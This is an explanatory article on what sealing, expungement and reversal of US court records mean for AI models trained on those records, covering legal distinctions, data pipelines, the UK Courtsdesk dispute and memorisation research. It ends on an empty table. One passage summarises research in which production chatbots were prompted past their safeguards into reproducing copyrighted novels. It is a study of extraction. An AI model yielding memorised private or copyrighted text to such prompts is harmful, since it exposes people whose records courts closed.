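# Expunged, sealed and reversed court records in trained AI models

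## Sealing, expungement, reversal and how a model learns from cases

A court record is the file a court keeps of a case, including the charge, the orders, the judgment and, if somebody appealed, the higher court's written opinion. In the United States, most of this is open to the public. Background-check companies buy records in bulk, and legal publishers reprint the opinions. AI developers also train models on them, using a computer to adjust each model's internal numbers until its output fits the records. Courts also close or destroy records, or cancel the judgments in them, often years after copies have been distributed. Changing the court's file does not change a model already trained on an old copy.

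The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research* gives a 2026 figure of 70 to 100 million American adults with an arrest or conviction record. The Initiative is an advocacy group that campaigns for automatic sealing, but its range is in line with other estimates, and nobody has a proper count. The usual figure of more than 70 million is extrapolated from FBI and state data, as NPR reported in *This lawyer believes in second chances. Now AI is providing a boost* (2026), and it includes some arrests that never led to a conviction. The R Street Institute's *Myth vs. Fact* (2026) estimates roughly one adult in three, or about 90 million. NPR cites a 2020 estimate by the law professor Colleen Chien that at least 20 million people could clear some or all of their record under existing law but had not done so.

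### What a court can do to its own record

Sealing closes a court record to the public, but the court or the police keep it. Expungement is a legal process that destroys or closes a criminal record and lets the person treat the matter, for most purposes, as if it had not happened. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) quotes the *Black's Law Dictionary* definition of "expunge", which is to erase or destroy, but warns that states differ vastly in how they clear records.

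An expunged record may or may not still exist. In Illinois, to expunge means to physically destroy or return the records, to strike the person's name from the public index, or both, according to the University of Illinois's *Expungement and Sealing*. The circuit court still keeps its own file and impounds it. North Carolina's courts used to delete expunged files and now seal them, but other agencies under an expunction order (the state's term) must still purge theirs, according to the UNC School of Government.

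Rubin (2026) writes in *Frequently Asked Questions about Expunctions and Other Relief* that North Carolina's expunction statutes aim to restore people to the status they had before the conviction, so an expunged conviction does not count as a prior conviction under the state's relief statutes. However, some of those statutes bar a second expunction for anyone who has already had one, and the state can apply that rule only if it keeps a note of the first.

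Reversal, vacatur and overruling act on the judgment and normally leave the case file open to the public. In a reversal, a higher court changes the result in the same case. Vacatur cancels a judgment, with or without a new one in its place. In overruling, a court deciding a later case, usually between different parties, declares that judges should no longer follow an earlier decision. The result for the earlier parties usually stands.

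In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Supreme Court held that states must provide a lawyer for felony defendants who cannot afford one. It reversed the judgment against Clarence Gideon, whom a new jury then acquitted. It also overruled *Betts v. Brady* (1942), which had held the opposite, but this did not change the judgment against Smith Betts.

| Event | The file | Public access | Legal truth of the event |
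|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing | Court and police keep it | Closed, with exceptions | The conviction stands |
| Expungement | Varies: some agencies destroy it, courts often keep it under seal | Closed, with exceptions | For most purposes, the person regains the status held before the case |
| Reversal | Stays, with the higher court's ruling added | Open | The old result falls; a retrial may follow |
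| Vacatur | Stays, with the cancelling order added | Open | The judgment has no further effect; a new one may replace it |
| Overruling | Stays | Open | The parties' result usually stands; the legal rule falls |

The last column needs care for reversed convictions, because a corrected model would have to get it right. Justia's *Nelson v. Colorado* (2017) summarises the leading American case, which the Supreme Court decided that year. Colorado had taken costs, fees and restitution from two people whose convictions were later invalidated. An appeal court reversed Shannon Nelson's convictions, and a second jury acquitted her. Madden's convictions were also invalidated after appeal, and the state did not retry the case. To refund the money, Colorado required each of them to bring a separate civil claim and prove innocence by clear and convincing evidence.

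The Court rejected this by seven votes to one. In the edited opinion that Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint in *Nelson v. Colorado*, Justice Ginsburg reasoned that once the convictions were "erased", the presumption of innocence came back, and a state may not treat a person "adjudged guilty of no crime" as guilty enough to keep the money. (Her "erased" is about legal effect. The opinion itself recounts the convictions in public.)

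Justice Alito agreed with the result but pointed out that courts reverse some convictions for reasons unrelated to innocence, such as evidence the jury should not have heard. A victim's civil judgment on the same facts could survive that kind of reversal. Some people who win an appeal can also be tried again, although neither Colorado defendant faced that prospect. An accurate statement about someone whose conviction was reversed can therefore say little more than that a court reversed it and the law presumes the person innocent. Saying that the person "was convicted" is out of date, but saying that they were "cleared of doing it" goes too far.

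### Automatic sealing

Traditionally, people who wanted a record closed had to ask a court. Under Clean Slate laws, the state finds eligible convictions and closes them after a waiting period. In *Unlocking Opportunity*, the Clean Slate Initiative reports that it has helped pass such laws in 13 states and Washington, D.C., affecting 18 million people.

New York's Clean Slate Act, which seals convictions after a waiting period, came into force on 16 November 2024. The wait is three years for a misdemeanour and eight for a felony, counted from the sentence or, for people who went to prison or jail, from their release. A new conviction restarts the waiting period. People on probation or parole, or with a charge pending, have to wait until that ends, and the court administration must recheck them at least quarterly. Sex offences are not sealed, nor are class A felonies, the most serious class,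 which includes murder. Class A drug felonies can be sealed. The bill took three years to pass, and the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, describes how legislators narrowed it during that time.

New York's courts have until 16 November 2027 to seal all eligible records, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *New York State's Clean Slate Act*. They were given this long because they must gather each person's convictions from every court in the state and match them to time spent in jail, on probation or on parole. They are still building the systems to do this.

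Agencies keep the records they seal under the Act. According to the statute, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Automatic sealing of convictions*, each agency marks its file as sealed, on the face of the paper or at the start of the digital record, and stops using it except where the law allows. The seventeen exceptions include access for courts and prosecutors in a pending criminal case, police forces hiring an officer, and officials who license guns. Researchers may have the data if all identifying information is removed first. A sealed conviction still counts as a prior conviction in a later prosecution where a prior would raise the penalty.

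The most important exclusion for language models is that the duty to mark records as sealed does not cover published court decisions and opinions, or the records and briefs on appeal. These are the documents most likely to be in a collection of case law. A sealed New York conviction that was once appealed can therefore remain readable, with the person's name, in the source most likely to have brought it into a language model's training data.

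Automatic laws also clear records on a much larger scale than older expungement laws, which worked one petition at a time. Connecticut, whose statute uses the word "erasure", has now cleared the records of all 170,000 eligible people after years of delay, as Ingram (2026) reported in *After delays, CT clears Clean Slate criminal erasure backlog*. A company that holds a model trained on Connecticut convictions faces a change on that scale.

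### Three kinds of judicial model

A judicial model is any model trained on court data. What an expungement or a reversal means for such a model depends on its inputs and outputs.

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss a court date. The model takes a short list of facts (age, the present charge, earlier arrests and convictions, missed hearings) and produces a number, or a band such as "low" or "high", which a judge or parole board may consult. It is trained on past defendants whose later conduct is on file. A conviction can be used in training, as one line among thousands, and again years later as an input when a court scores the same person on a new charge. Removing it from the later input is ordinary record-keeping, but removing it from the training is difficult.

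A judgment predictor takes the facts of a dispute, often with the charge, court and statute, and predicts a likely result, such as whether an appeal will be allowed or how long a sentence will be. It is trained on decided cases, each labeled with its outcome. If a conviction is later reversed, its label becomes wrong for a model meant to predict how cases finally end, but stays correct for one meant to predict what trial courts decide.

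A legal language model trains on running text, which includes court opinions, statutes and usually a great deal of the general web. Given a question or a draft, it produces more text. Of the three, only this one can print a person's name next to an offence. Many legal products add retrieval, which means looking up documents in an outside database when answering. An editor can correct or delete a document in that database in the ordinary way, but nobody can do the same to a sentence the model learned in training.

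### What training does with a record

The reason lies in how training works. A model is a large formula, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it. A simple risk score may have ten weights, while a large language model has billions. Training starts from weights that are more or less arbitrary. The computer puts a training example through the formula, measures how wrong the output is, and nudges every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

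w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the error, η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w is how fast the error grows as w grows. Training repeats this update with one example after another, many millions of times for a large model.

A language model's error measures how poorly it predicted the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Given "the jury convicted the defendant of", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the word that actually follows. If that word is "fraud" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the error is about 0.7. If the model gave it one in a hundred, the error is about 4.6, and training usually adjusts the model's weights much more.

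A finished model contains weights, not the files it was trained on, so it has no row for a given defendant that someone could look up and delete. Any trace of the defendant's record that remains is a set of small adjustments spread over the weights. Each later adjustment started from the weights the earlier ones had produced, so nobody can simply subtract one record afterwards. Without that record, all the later adjustments would have been slightly different too.

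How much a trained model retains of an individual case varies greatly. Suppose a crude risk score is based on 1,000 past defendants with a theft conviction, of whom 400 were rearrested, so it estimates a 40% risk for such people. Removing one of the 400 changes the estimate to 399 in 999, or 39.94%, and nobody could learn anything about that person from the new figure. But a language model trained on a dozen copies of an opinion containing the same person's name and offence may be able to reproduce them. This is called memorisation, which means that a model retains specific training content that can be extracted from it.

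To remove something from a trained model, engineers first divide the training records into a forget set, which they want to remove, and a retain set, which they want to keep. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Engineers can reach it by retraining, or try to approximate it by editing the weights.

Deciding which documents belong in a forget set takes work. The Indiana Supreme Court faced a similar task in *B.A. v. State of Indiana* (2026), after a lower court expunged the records of a man's arrest and charges. It sealed the appeal file and replaced its 2020 opinion online with a redacted version. It also told its clerk to replace any weekly case list that included the case, had its case summaries removed or redacted, and sent the redacted opinion to publishers including LexisNexis, Wolters Kluwer and the publisher of Westlaw. A developer's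 forget set would need all of those documents, plus every later opinion that cites the case by the man's name.

### Two invented cases

Two made-up examples show why "fix the model" can mean opposite things.

In case A, a jury convicts a person of shoplifting in 2017. The appeal fails, and in 2018 the appeals court publishes its opinion online under the person's full name. The opinion settles a small point about how to prove intent at a self-service till, and later opinions cite it. In 2026 a court expunges the conviction. Under Indiana's statute, as FindLaw printed it in January 2024, the courts would remove the name from the opinion on the state's website and give publishers redacted copies from then on, but they would not have to destroy existing copies. A language model trained in 2025 has the version with the name in its training data.

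Case A calls for erasing the record from the model. Nobody has found anything wrong with the judgment, and its point about intent is still good law, so the link between this person and this offence is what has to be removed. A correction would make things worse, because "Convicted of shoplifting in 2017, expunged in 2026" is accurate but publishes exactly what the court closed. New York's "sealed" mark works because only people with permission are supposed to open the file. In a public chatbot's answer, the same mark would tell anyone who asked that a record exists.

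In case B, a jury convicts a bookkeeper of fraud in 2022. Newspapers report the conviction, and the trial judge's written ruling goes online. In 2026 an appeals court reverses the conviction because the evidence was insufficient to prove intent to deceive, a ruling that also bars a second trial. The training data for the model from 2025 includes the conviction but not the reversal.

Case B calls for correction, so the model should say that the conviction was reversed. None of this is secret, and the bookkeeper has good reason to want the reversal known. Removing the trial ruling from the model would leave in place the newspaper stories that report the guilty verdict but not the reversal. It would also fail a lawyer who asks about the ruling and needs to know that it was reversed.

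The bookkeeper may still want a model both to explain the reversal and to leave the charge unmentioned. While the old stories circulate, the reversal is the best answer to them, but if state law later allows the file to be expunged, silence may be better. A model cannot do both in one answer, because explaining the reversal means mentioning the charge. Indiana's use of initials suggests a partial solution. A model could discuss the reversed case under initials when asked about the law of fraud, and leave it out when asked about the bookkeeper by name. That might work for an obscure case, but it would do little for Shannon Nelson, whose name is in the title of the decision that got her money back.

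## How court records enter training data and what the weights keep

An opinion like the shoplifting one in case A passes through several holders before a language model trains on it, and each keeps a copy. A later court order affects only the copies whose holders hear about it and act on it, whether because they must or because they choose to.

### From the docket to the model

The path starts at the docket, a court's running list of everything filed and decided in a case. The US federal courts put dockets and filings online through PACER, which charges for access. Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free browser extension called RECAP that adds whatever its users buy on PACER to a free public archive.

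That archive is part of CourtListener, the group's main website. According to Free Law Project's *CourtListener Research and Awareness Website*, the archive covers nearly every federal case, with hundreds of millions of docket entries, and the site also holds over ten million opinions. Many of the older opinions come from the Caselaw Access Project, for which Harvard's law library scanned the printed volumes of American case law. An agreement with a legal technology company used to limit bulk downloads of that collection, but the limits have expired, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Transitions for the Caselaw Access Project* (2024). CourtListener includes all of the project's cases.

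Developers can take a live replica of the CourtListener database, download bulk files or query it through an API, according to Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data*. The group regenerates its bulk files every quarter, and its *Bulk Legal Data* also offers about two terabytes of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each opinion. Other people repost what they download. Hugging Face's *Courtlistener Data* is one such copy, converted to a more convenient format. The Caselaw Access Project's *Access Limits* points readers to copies of its Illinois cases on the data-sharing sites Harvard Dataverse and Kaggle.

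Researchers build training collections from court records. Henderson, Krass, Zheng and colleagues (2022) assembled *Pile of Law*, 256 gigabytes of English-language legal text that includes opinions from CourtListener. They also suggested that developers could learn what to filter out from courts' own practices, such as sealing files and using initials for children. This is sensible, but the filter reflects the records as they stood at collection, so it would treat a case sealed three years later as public.

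The Common Pile, a large open training collection, contains 6.7 million cases from the Caselaw Access Project and CourtListener, and its makers used it to train a family of language models called Comma (Willison, 2025). Commercial developers rarely publish a list of their training documents, so outsiders can usually only infer that a particular court opinion was used to train their models.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, compress them or train them further on other text. Each resulting version is made from the published weights, and the developer cannot recall any of these copies.

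### Where a sealing order stops

CourtListener has the most detailed public rules, and they are fairly strict about keeping records. Free Law Project's *CourtListener.com Content Removal Policy*, last changed in July 2026, lets anyone ask the group to hide a page from search engines, and it will generally agree. It won't remove a public document without a court order. If the order requires expungement or redaction, staff generally replace the name with initials or black boxes and add a note at the top explaining the change. They don't change other documents unless the order specifically requires it, so in case A the later opinions citing the shoplifting case by name would stay unchanged.

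Free Law Project's staff guide, *Sealing or redacting a document on CourtListener*, also requires the order to come from the same court as the document. An expungement order usually comes from a trial court, but the document most likely to carry the name into a language model is an appeals court's opinion, so on a plain reading of the guide, the order would not cover it. The Indiana Supreme Court avoided this problem in the B.A. case by redacting its own opinion and sending publishers the new version. A federal filing's disappearance from PACER is enough on its own, but a state document's disappearance from a court website proves nothing, because state courts take documents down all the time.

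When a removal request qualifies, staff delete the file from CourtListener's storage and from the Internet Archive, along with the text and other data they extracted from it. According to Free Law Project's *Court Warnings About Our Systems* (2023), removing an accidentally public filing usually takes a few minutes.

Finding out that a court has sealed a record is much slower. PACER holds about two billion documents, any of which a court can seal at any time. Free Law Project knows of no automatic way to check except to look at each one, so it relies on reports. Someone whose record was just sealed has to know that CourtListener exists, find the page and send in the order. Under an automatic Clean Slate law, that person may not know the record was sealed.

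Courts can also order the holders to remove records, with mixed results. In September 2020 a federal court in New York told Free Law Project to take down the whole docket of an employment discrimination case that the court had dismissed in 2017. The plaintiff said that online references to the case had hurt her search for work. Carver (2020) recounts in *Victory For Public Access To Court Documents* that the order also covered Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a law firm's blog post, but not Westlaw or Lexis. Free Law Project blocked the page and then objected. It argued in its *Letter from FLP re Removal Order 12cv6758* (2020) that the order did not extend to the dozens of other records in its collection that cited the case. In December the court reversed itself and unsealed the case, holding that a private litigant's general worry about reputation and jobs could not outweigh the public's right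 to the filings. A person with a statutory right to expungement has a stronger claim than this civil plaintiff, who had no such right. Free Law Project (2018) also announced that it would not comply with removal demands under the EU's data protection law, which it does not think applies to it.

The steps in the staff guide don't cover bulk files that others have already downloaded. The next quarterly file should no longer contain the name, but copies of the previous one still do. Worse, anyone with both files can compare them and see which names were replaced with initials.

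| Where the copy sits | What a later order does there |
|---|---|
| The court's website or PACER | The court closes or redacts the file |
| CourtListener | Staff remove or redact the document after someone sends a valid order, or after it leaves PACER |
| Bulk files already downloaded, and reposted copies | Nothing, unless the holder hears of the order and acts |
| Research collections and training sets | Nothing, unless the maintainer rebuilds the collection |
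| The model's weights | Nothing, even if the developer deletes the training files |
| Downloaded or further-trained copies of the model | Nothing, and the developer cannot recall them |

England and Wales try to close some of this gap by contract. Anyone may read and reuse single judgments on the National Archives' website, but training AI on them in bulk requires a free licence, according to the Archives' *When you need permission*. The Archives' licence template, *Re-use of Court Judgments and Tribunal Decisions* (2024), requires the licensee to remove any judgment that the Archives stops publishing or that a court replaces with a revised version. If the licence ends, the licensee must return all copies, or erase them and provide a certificate. An order therefore reaches one stage further than it does in the American system. But the template has no term about trained models, so a licensee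 could delete a withdrawn judgment, truthfully certify the deletion, and keep using a model trained on it.

### The Courtsdesk dispute

The British government tested its power to recall court data in 2025 and 2026, when it told a small company to delete 4.8 million records.

Courtsdesk, which the journalist Enda Leahy founded, runs a searchable service for court reporters. In 2020 HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which administers the courts of England and Wales, began sending it lists of upcoming hearings and registers of what happened at them from the magistrates' courts, where criminal cases begin. The renewed agreement, HMCTS (2021), provided for lists with each defendant's name, age, address, alleged offence and, where available, date of birth. Courtsdesk could not pass the raw information to any third party except its lawyers. It also had to destroy the information, and "any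 data product produced from that information", within six months unless HMCTS authorised otherwise.

The agreement expired in March 2022, but both sides carried on. According to *Between a Rock and a Hard Case* (Leahy, 2026), HMCTS approved this in writing dozens of times, and the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, approved a new formal agreement in July 2025. HMCTS then raised a concern about a test feature, and on 19 November 2025 it gave Courtsdesk notice to stop receiving data and delete everything it held by 19 December. On the last day, Courtsdesk sent the formal letter that comes before a judicial review, in which a court decides whether the government acted lawfully. The government moved the deadline to 9 February 2026.

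Sackman gave her reasons in the House of Commons the day after that deadline passed, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. She said that Courtsdesk had breached the agreement by sharing private information about defendants and victims with an AI company, and that at least 700 cases were involved. In her written answer *Law Reporting*, Sackman (2026) said the information included full names, addresses and dates of birth. She also said that Courtsdesk had broken the six-month limit by building a historic database at all.

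Leahy said Courtsdesk had hired the AI company to test an idea, The Journal reported in *UK's Ministry of Justice orders deletion of court reporting database*. He said the contract barred the company from using the data for anything else, sharing it, or training any AI model on it. Lord Jackson told the House of Lords that the test ran in an encrypted space that wiped itself every 24 hours, according to Hansard. Lord Keen argued that a firm processing data under such a contract is not a "third party" in data protection law. The minister, Baroness Levitt, responded by questioning why, if nothing was wrong, Courtsdesk had not asked first.

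Both sides have a point. Hiring a processor can be lawful under data protection law and still break an agreement that let only lawyers see the raw data. The ministers look right about the agreement's wording, but their case was weaker on whether it still bound anyone. Leahy says the government's lawyers later argued that no contract or licence existed, after HMCTS had based its notice on breaches of that arrangement. Sackman told MPs that Courtsdesk accepted it had broken the agreement, but the Conservative MP Kieran Mullan replied that the company had always denied it.

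Sackman told MPs that her ministry's own data officer had judged the sharing below the threshold for reporting a data breach to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. Leahy attributed that finding to the regulator itself, which Hansard does not support. In her written answers, Sackman objected to the sharing but did not allege that anyone trained a model on the data. If the contract and the daily wipe worked as Leahy describes, no model's weights hold any of it. The clause against training was the more important safeguard, because wiping the test space each night would not have affected a model that had already learned from the data.

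The strongest objections to deletion were about open justice. More than 1,500 reporters from 39 outlets had used the service, according to Legal Cheek's *Blow for open justice* (2026), and Courtsdesk had counted 1.6 million criminal hearings that went ahead without advance notice to the press. In the Commons Justice Committee's *Courtsdesk* (2026), the chair worried that the information would become inaccessible. Ministers answered that the courts still had every original and that journalists could ask for them. That was true, but the archive also joined up each case's hearings and flagged 261,525 cases with reporting restrictions. Courts often fail to repeat these restrictions on later lists, so deleting the archive would have destroyed a good deal of information about whom the press must not name.

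Leahy gave up on 18 February and announced that the archive would be deleted the next day. A court challenge could have cost as much as £150,000, plus the government's costs if Courtsdesk lost. That evening a government letter arrived asking him to hold off. The law firm Wiggin's *Open Justice* and Bristows (2026) both describe this as a withdrawal of the deletion demand; Bristows acted for Courtsdesk. Sackman never quite promised that the demand would not return. When asked for an assurance on 17 March, she talked about new licences (Hansard, *Transparency in Court Proceedings*).

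Those licences opened in July. HMCTS (2026) requires anyone who wants to analyse its published court lists in bulk by computer to apply, submit a data protection assessment and satisfy a panel. According to a summary of the Justice Committee's *Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP* (2026), a judge chairs the panel, and the licence limits how long holders may keep the data and forbids sharing it with large language models. The government therefore controls the data at the point of release, which is much easier than chasing copies afterwards, but the licences do nothing about copies already released under looser terms.

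### Three kinds of trace

After a model trains on a record, its weights may keep the record in one or more of three forms.

A trained model can keep a court record in three forms. The most obvious is verbatim text, where the model continues a passage word for word when given its opening. The second is a fact about a named person. Asked about the shoplifter in case A, the model answers "convicted in 2017", even if it cannot recite a line of the opinion. The third is a small statistical influence on the model's output for other people, like that of the one theft defendant in the crude risk score. Language models can keep all three forms, while risk scores and most judgment predictors keep only the third, at least when their inputs are short lists of facts.

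Repetition is the main reason a model can recite a text that would otherwise influence it only faintly. The slope of the training error −log p with respect to the model's raw score for the correct word is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that word. An expected word therefore has a slope near 0 and barely changes the weights, while a surprising word has a slope near −1 and changes them more. A model that already knows English predicts "the jury convicted the" well, so it learns little from those words. General knowledge of language doesn't predict the surname that follows, so the model can only reduce the error by storing the name. Later training on other text tends to weaken the effect of one exposure, but ten exposures push the weights in the same direction ten times.

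*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often, on average, as one that appeared once. This is why developers remove duplicates before training. Court opinions are hard to deduplicate because a scan of a printed volume, a PDF from the court's website and a long quotation in a later brief all differ slightly, and a filter that looks for identical documents will keep every one of them.

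News stories about a case state the same facts in different words, while copies of an opinion repeat the same text. The varied wording seems to be what lets a model answer questions about the case. In part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of invented people. Models trained on a single version of each biography could reproduce the text but answered only about a tenth of the questions about it correctly. With several rewordings of each biography, accuracy rose well above 90%. If real news works the same way, a chatbot is more likely to mention a conviction that local papers covered five times than one in an opinion that a dozen databases copied but no newspaper covered.

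The same pattern holds for real cases. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) tested language models on factual questions about federal cases. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on those from the district courts, where most federal cases end, and they did better on prominent cases than on obscure ones. Those models are old now, but there is no reason to expect the ordering to have changed. A model can probably give facts about a case like Shannon Nelson's, which went to the Supreme Court, but probably not about most people's sealed misdemeanours.

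### What researchers have extracted

In the standard test for verbatim memory, a researcher gives the model a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the next fifty tokens (the word fragments that models work in) exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) reports that a six-billion-weight model could complete at least 1% of its training data this way. The share grew with the size of the model, the number of copies of the text in the training data and the length of the prompt. A longer excerpt from a court opinion is therefore more likely to make a model produce the text that follows, and people who already have half of a sealed document are best placed to get the rest.

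Reproducing fifty tokens exactly is a demanding test because the probabilities multiply. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole passage about once in 200 tries. At 0.99, it does so about three times in five. Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used models whose weights are public, so they could calculate the probability of each passage instead of sampling thousands of answers. The largest models had not memorised most of the books tested. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, and could regenerate nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its first line alone.

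Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same on four commercial systems, where outsiders see only the answers. They gave each model the opening of a book, repeatedly asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. For the Harry Potter novel, the best run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, compared with 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% for Grok 3. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% before it refused to continue. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 needed prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

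That 4.0% measures how well the safeguards held and is weak evidence of what the weights contain. A developer who trains a chatbot to decline questions about a sealed case helps the person concerned, but the record may still be in the weights, available to anyone who finds the right prompt.

Results about novels probably carry over to famous judgments such as *Gideon v. Wainwright*, which must appear in part or whole on thousands of web pages. An ordinary appeal over a shoplifting conviction is closer to the many books that even the largest models had not memorised. Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models of this type can store about 3.6 bits per weight, or roughly 3 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. The Pile of Law alone contains 256 gigabytes of text, so most opinions can't be stored word for word. But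 the harmful part of case A is a name, an offence and a year, which take up only a few dozen bits and could still be stored.

*Large-Language Memorization During the Classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (2025) had models sort Supreme Court decisions into 15 broad topics and then into 279 narrow ones. Prompted models such as DeepSeek scored about two points higher than older models in the BERT family, which need separate training for each task. These scores don't directly test memorization of court records, because a model could do well either by remembering the case or by reading the opinion competently.

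### One row and one opinion

This example uses invented numbers to show the difference in scale. Suppose a risk score is fitted to data on 50,000 past defendants using logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. For simplicity, the score has one input, the number of earlier convictions, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a typical spread of 1. Predicted risks are around 30%.

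One man in the data scored 2 on that input. The model gave him a 30% risk, and he was rearrested, so the error on his row is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The usual approximation for how much a single row moves a fitted weight is:

Δw ≈ (error × input) / (N × p(1 − p))

Here N is the number of rows and p is the typical predicted risk, so the denominator is 50,000 × 0.21 = 10,500. His row moved the weight on earlier convictions by 0.7 × 2 / 10,500, or about 0.00013, and moved the model's baseline by half that. If a court expunges his case and the company refits the model without it, the next defendant with the same history gets 29.993% instead of 30%. A judge who sees a whole-number percentage, or only the word "medium", would almost never see a difference.

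A single record can still have a large effect when its category is rare. Suppose a model has a separate weight for an unusual offence, and only three people in the data had committed it, two of whom were rearrested. The model will put that group's risk at about 67%. Without one of the two rearrested people, the estimate would be 50%, so that person's record raises the predicted risk of the next person charged with the offence by about 17 percentage points.

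Suppose a language model is trained on the opinion in case A. Before training on any text about the case, it might give the defendant's surname a probability of 1 in 10,000 after the words that introduce the name, an error of 9.2. Say the training set has twelve slightly different copies of the opinion, and by the end of training the probability is 0.95, an error of 0.05. Those twelve documents made the name 9,500 times more likely. They might be a few thousandths of a percent of the training text, or much less, and nearly all of their effect falls on one person.

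Removing one of the twelve copies and retraining would probably change the weights very little, because the other eleven move them in the same direction. The forget set has to include all twelve copies and the news stories.

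## What American sealing and expungement orders require

In June 2006 a New Jersey judge expunged the 1993 drug conviction of a man the courts call G.D. The order, which G.D. had prepared himself, listed the agencies that had to close their files but omitted the state's Department of Corrections. The department continued to show the conviction on its public website until August 2008. It removed the entry only after a lawyer for people G.D. was suing noticed it and told G.D.'s lawyer, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *G.D. v. Bernard Kenny and The Hudson County Democratic Organization, Inc* (2011).

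An expungement order binds only the bodies it names and anyone else a statute adds, so it does not bind most of those who hold a court opinion before a model is trained on it.

### Whom the order binds

Under the New Jersey statute in G.D.'s case, an agency that receives notice must move the record from its files to a designated person's custody and tell most people who ask that there is no record. The record still exists, and courts can use it to set bail, choose a sentence or decide on parole. Risk scores inform those decisions, so it is apparently lawful for a New Jersey court to count an expunged conviction in a bail score. It would be odd to allow that but require the conviction to be excluded from the score's training data.

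Even state agencies can fall outside an expungement order. In 1986 a New Jersey appeals court let the state's Real Estate Commission keep its information about a realtor's expunged conviction, because the statute covered courts and law enforcement bodies but not licensing agencies.

Expungement orders have even less reach over private holders of records. In G.D.'s case, nobody argued that a newspaper must remove an old story from its archive, or that the judiciary must cut pages from its bound volumes of published cases. The court also noted that data companies may copy a conviction record long before it is expunged, and that the judiciary has no power to correct their databases. The judges had background-check companies in mind, but an AI developer is in much the same position.

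### Why a true report stays lawful

G.D. had worked part-time for a local politician, Brian Stack. When Stack ran for the state senate in 2007, the county Democratic organisation backed another candidate and mailed out thousands of flyers with G.D.'s photograph. One called him a drug dealer who had gone to jail for five years for selling cocaine near a public school. G.D. sued for defamation and invasion of privacy.

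The plaintiff argued that defamation requires a false statement, and that because New Jersey law deemed his conviction not to have occurred, anyone who said it had occurred was saying something false. The court unanimously rejected this argument. The statute generally permits a person "to misrepresent his past", but it doesn't require anyone else to do the same, whether or not they know about the order.

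The privacy claims failed because G.D. had pleaded guilty in open court and the judgment had been public for thirteen years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had urged the court to treat an expunged conviction as a private fact even though it is true. EPIC's *G.D. v. Kenny* summarises its brief, which argued that expungement is a court's judgment about fairness and deserves respect however technology changes.

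G.D. could also point to a New Jersey criminal statute that makes it an offence to reveal an arrest or conviction while knowing that it has been expunged. The statute's wording covers almost anybody, but the court read it as binding only employees of the agencies that hold the records, and perhaps their accomplices, because punishing anyone else would probably violate the First Amendment. Under the Supreme Court decisions the court relied on, a state can punish someone for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information only through a narrow rule that serves an interest of the highest order, if it can do so at all.

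The federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont reached a similar result in *Martin v. Hearst* (2015). Connecticut police arrested Lorraine Martin on drug charges in 2010, and local news outlets reported it. Prosecutors dropped the charges and the state erased the records. State law then deemed her never to have been arrested and let her say so under oath. The judges reasoned that this legal fiction about her status could not make a true report false, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Statute allowing 'erasure' of arrest records doesn't require newspapers to erase news* (2015). The Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to Prison Legal News' *Second Circuit*.

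Martin also argued that the stories misled readers by leaving out that prosecutors had dropped the case. True statements can defame someone through what they omit. The court gave the example of a Tennessee newspaper that reported that a woman had found her husband at another woman's home and shot at them both, but left out that several neighbours were there too and that the shooting was an accident. The court held that Martin's stories implied nothing untrue, because reasonable readers know that police arrest some people who turn out to be innocent and that prosecutors sometimes drop charges.

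A developer whose chatbot reports the shoplifting conviction in case A would probably be protected in the same way. The bookkeeper in case B has a better claim, although neither court decided a case like it. "A jury convicted the bookkeeper in 2022" is still true after the reversal, but readers who know that arrests often lead to no conviction do not expect convictions to be reversed, so leaving out the reversal misleads them more than leaving out dropped charges would. A chatbot's answer also sounds current, whereas a newspaper story carries a date. The New Jersey court left some room for such a claim when it distinguished G.D.'s case from one where somebody widely publicises a charge and knowingly omits that it proved baseless. But it would be hard to prove that a developer knew about the reversal before someone told it.

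*Martin* rests on the wording of Connecticut's statute. The opinion doesn't discuss the First Amendment, according to *Reports on Expunged Arrest Can't Be Erased From the Internet*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog. Goldman is certain that a law extending erasure to outside publishers would violate the First Amendment. Some legislatures have nonetheless written laws that apply to private holders of these records.

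### Texas and the word "destroy"

Section 411.0851 of the Texas Government Code applies to private entities that compile criminal history information and distribute it for payment. Once such an entity has notice of an expunction or a nondisclosure order (the Texas form of sealing), it "shall destroy and may not disseminate" the information it holds about that case. The legislature added the section in 2007, and the current version took effect in January 2025.

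Whether "destroy" could cover a model's weights also depends on the words around it. The table shows how that wording might apply to two models, a risk score that a background-check company fitted to records it bought from the state and a general chatbot trained on published court opinions.

| Words of the statute | The company's risk score | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
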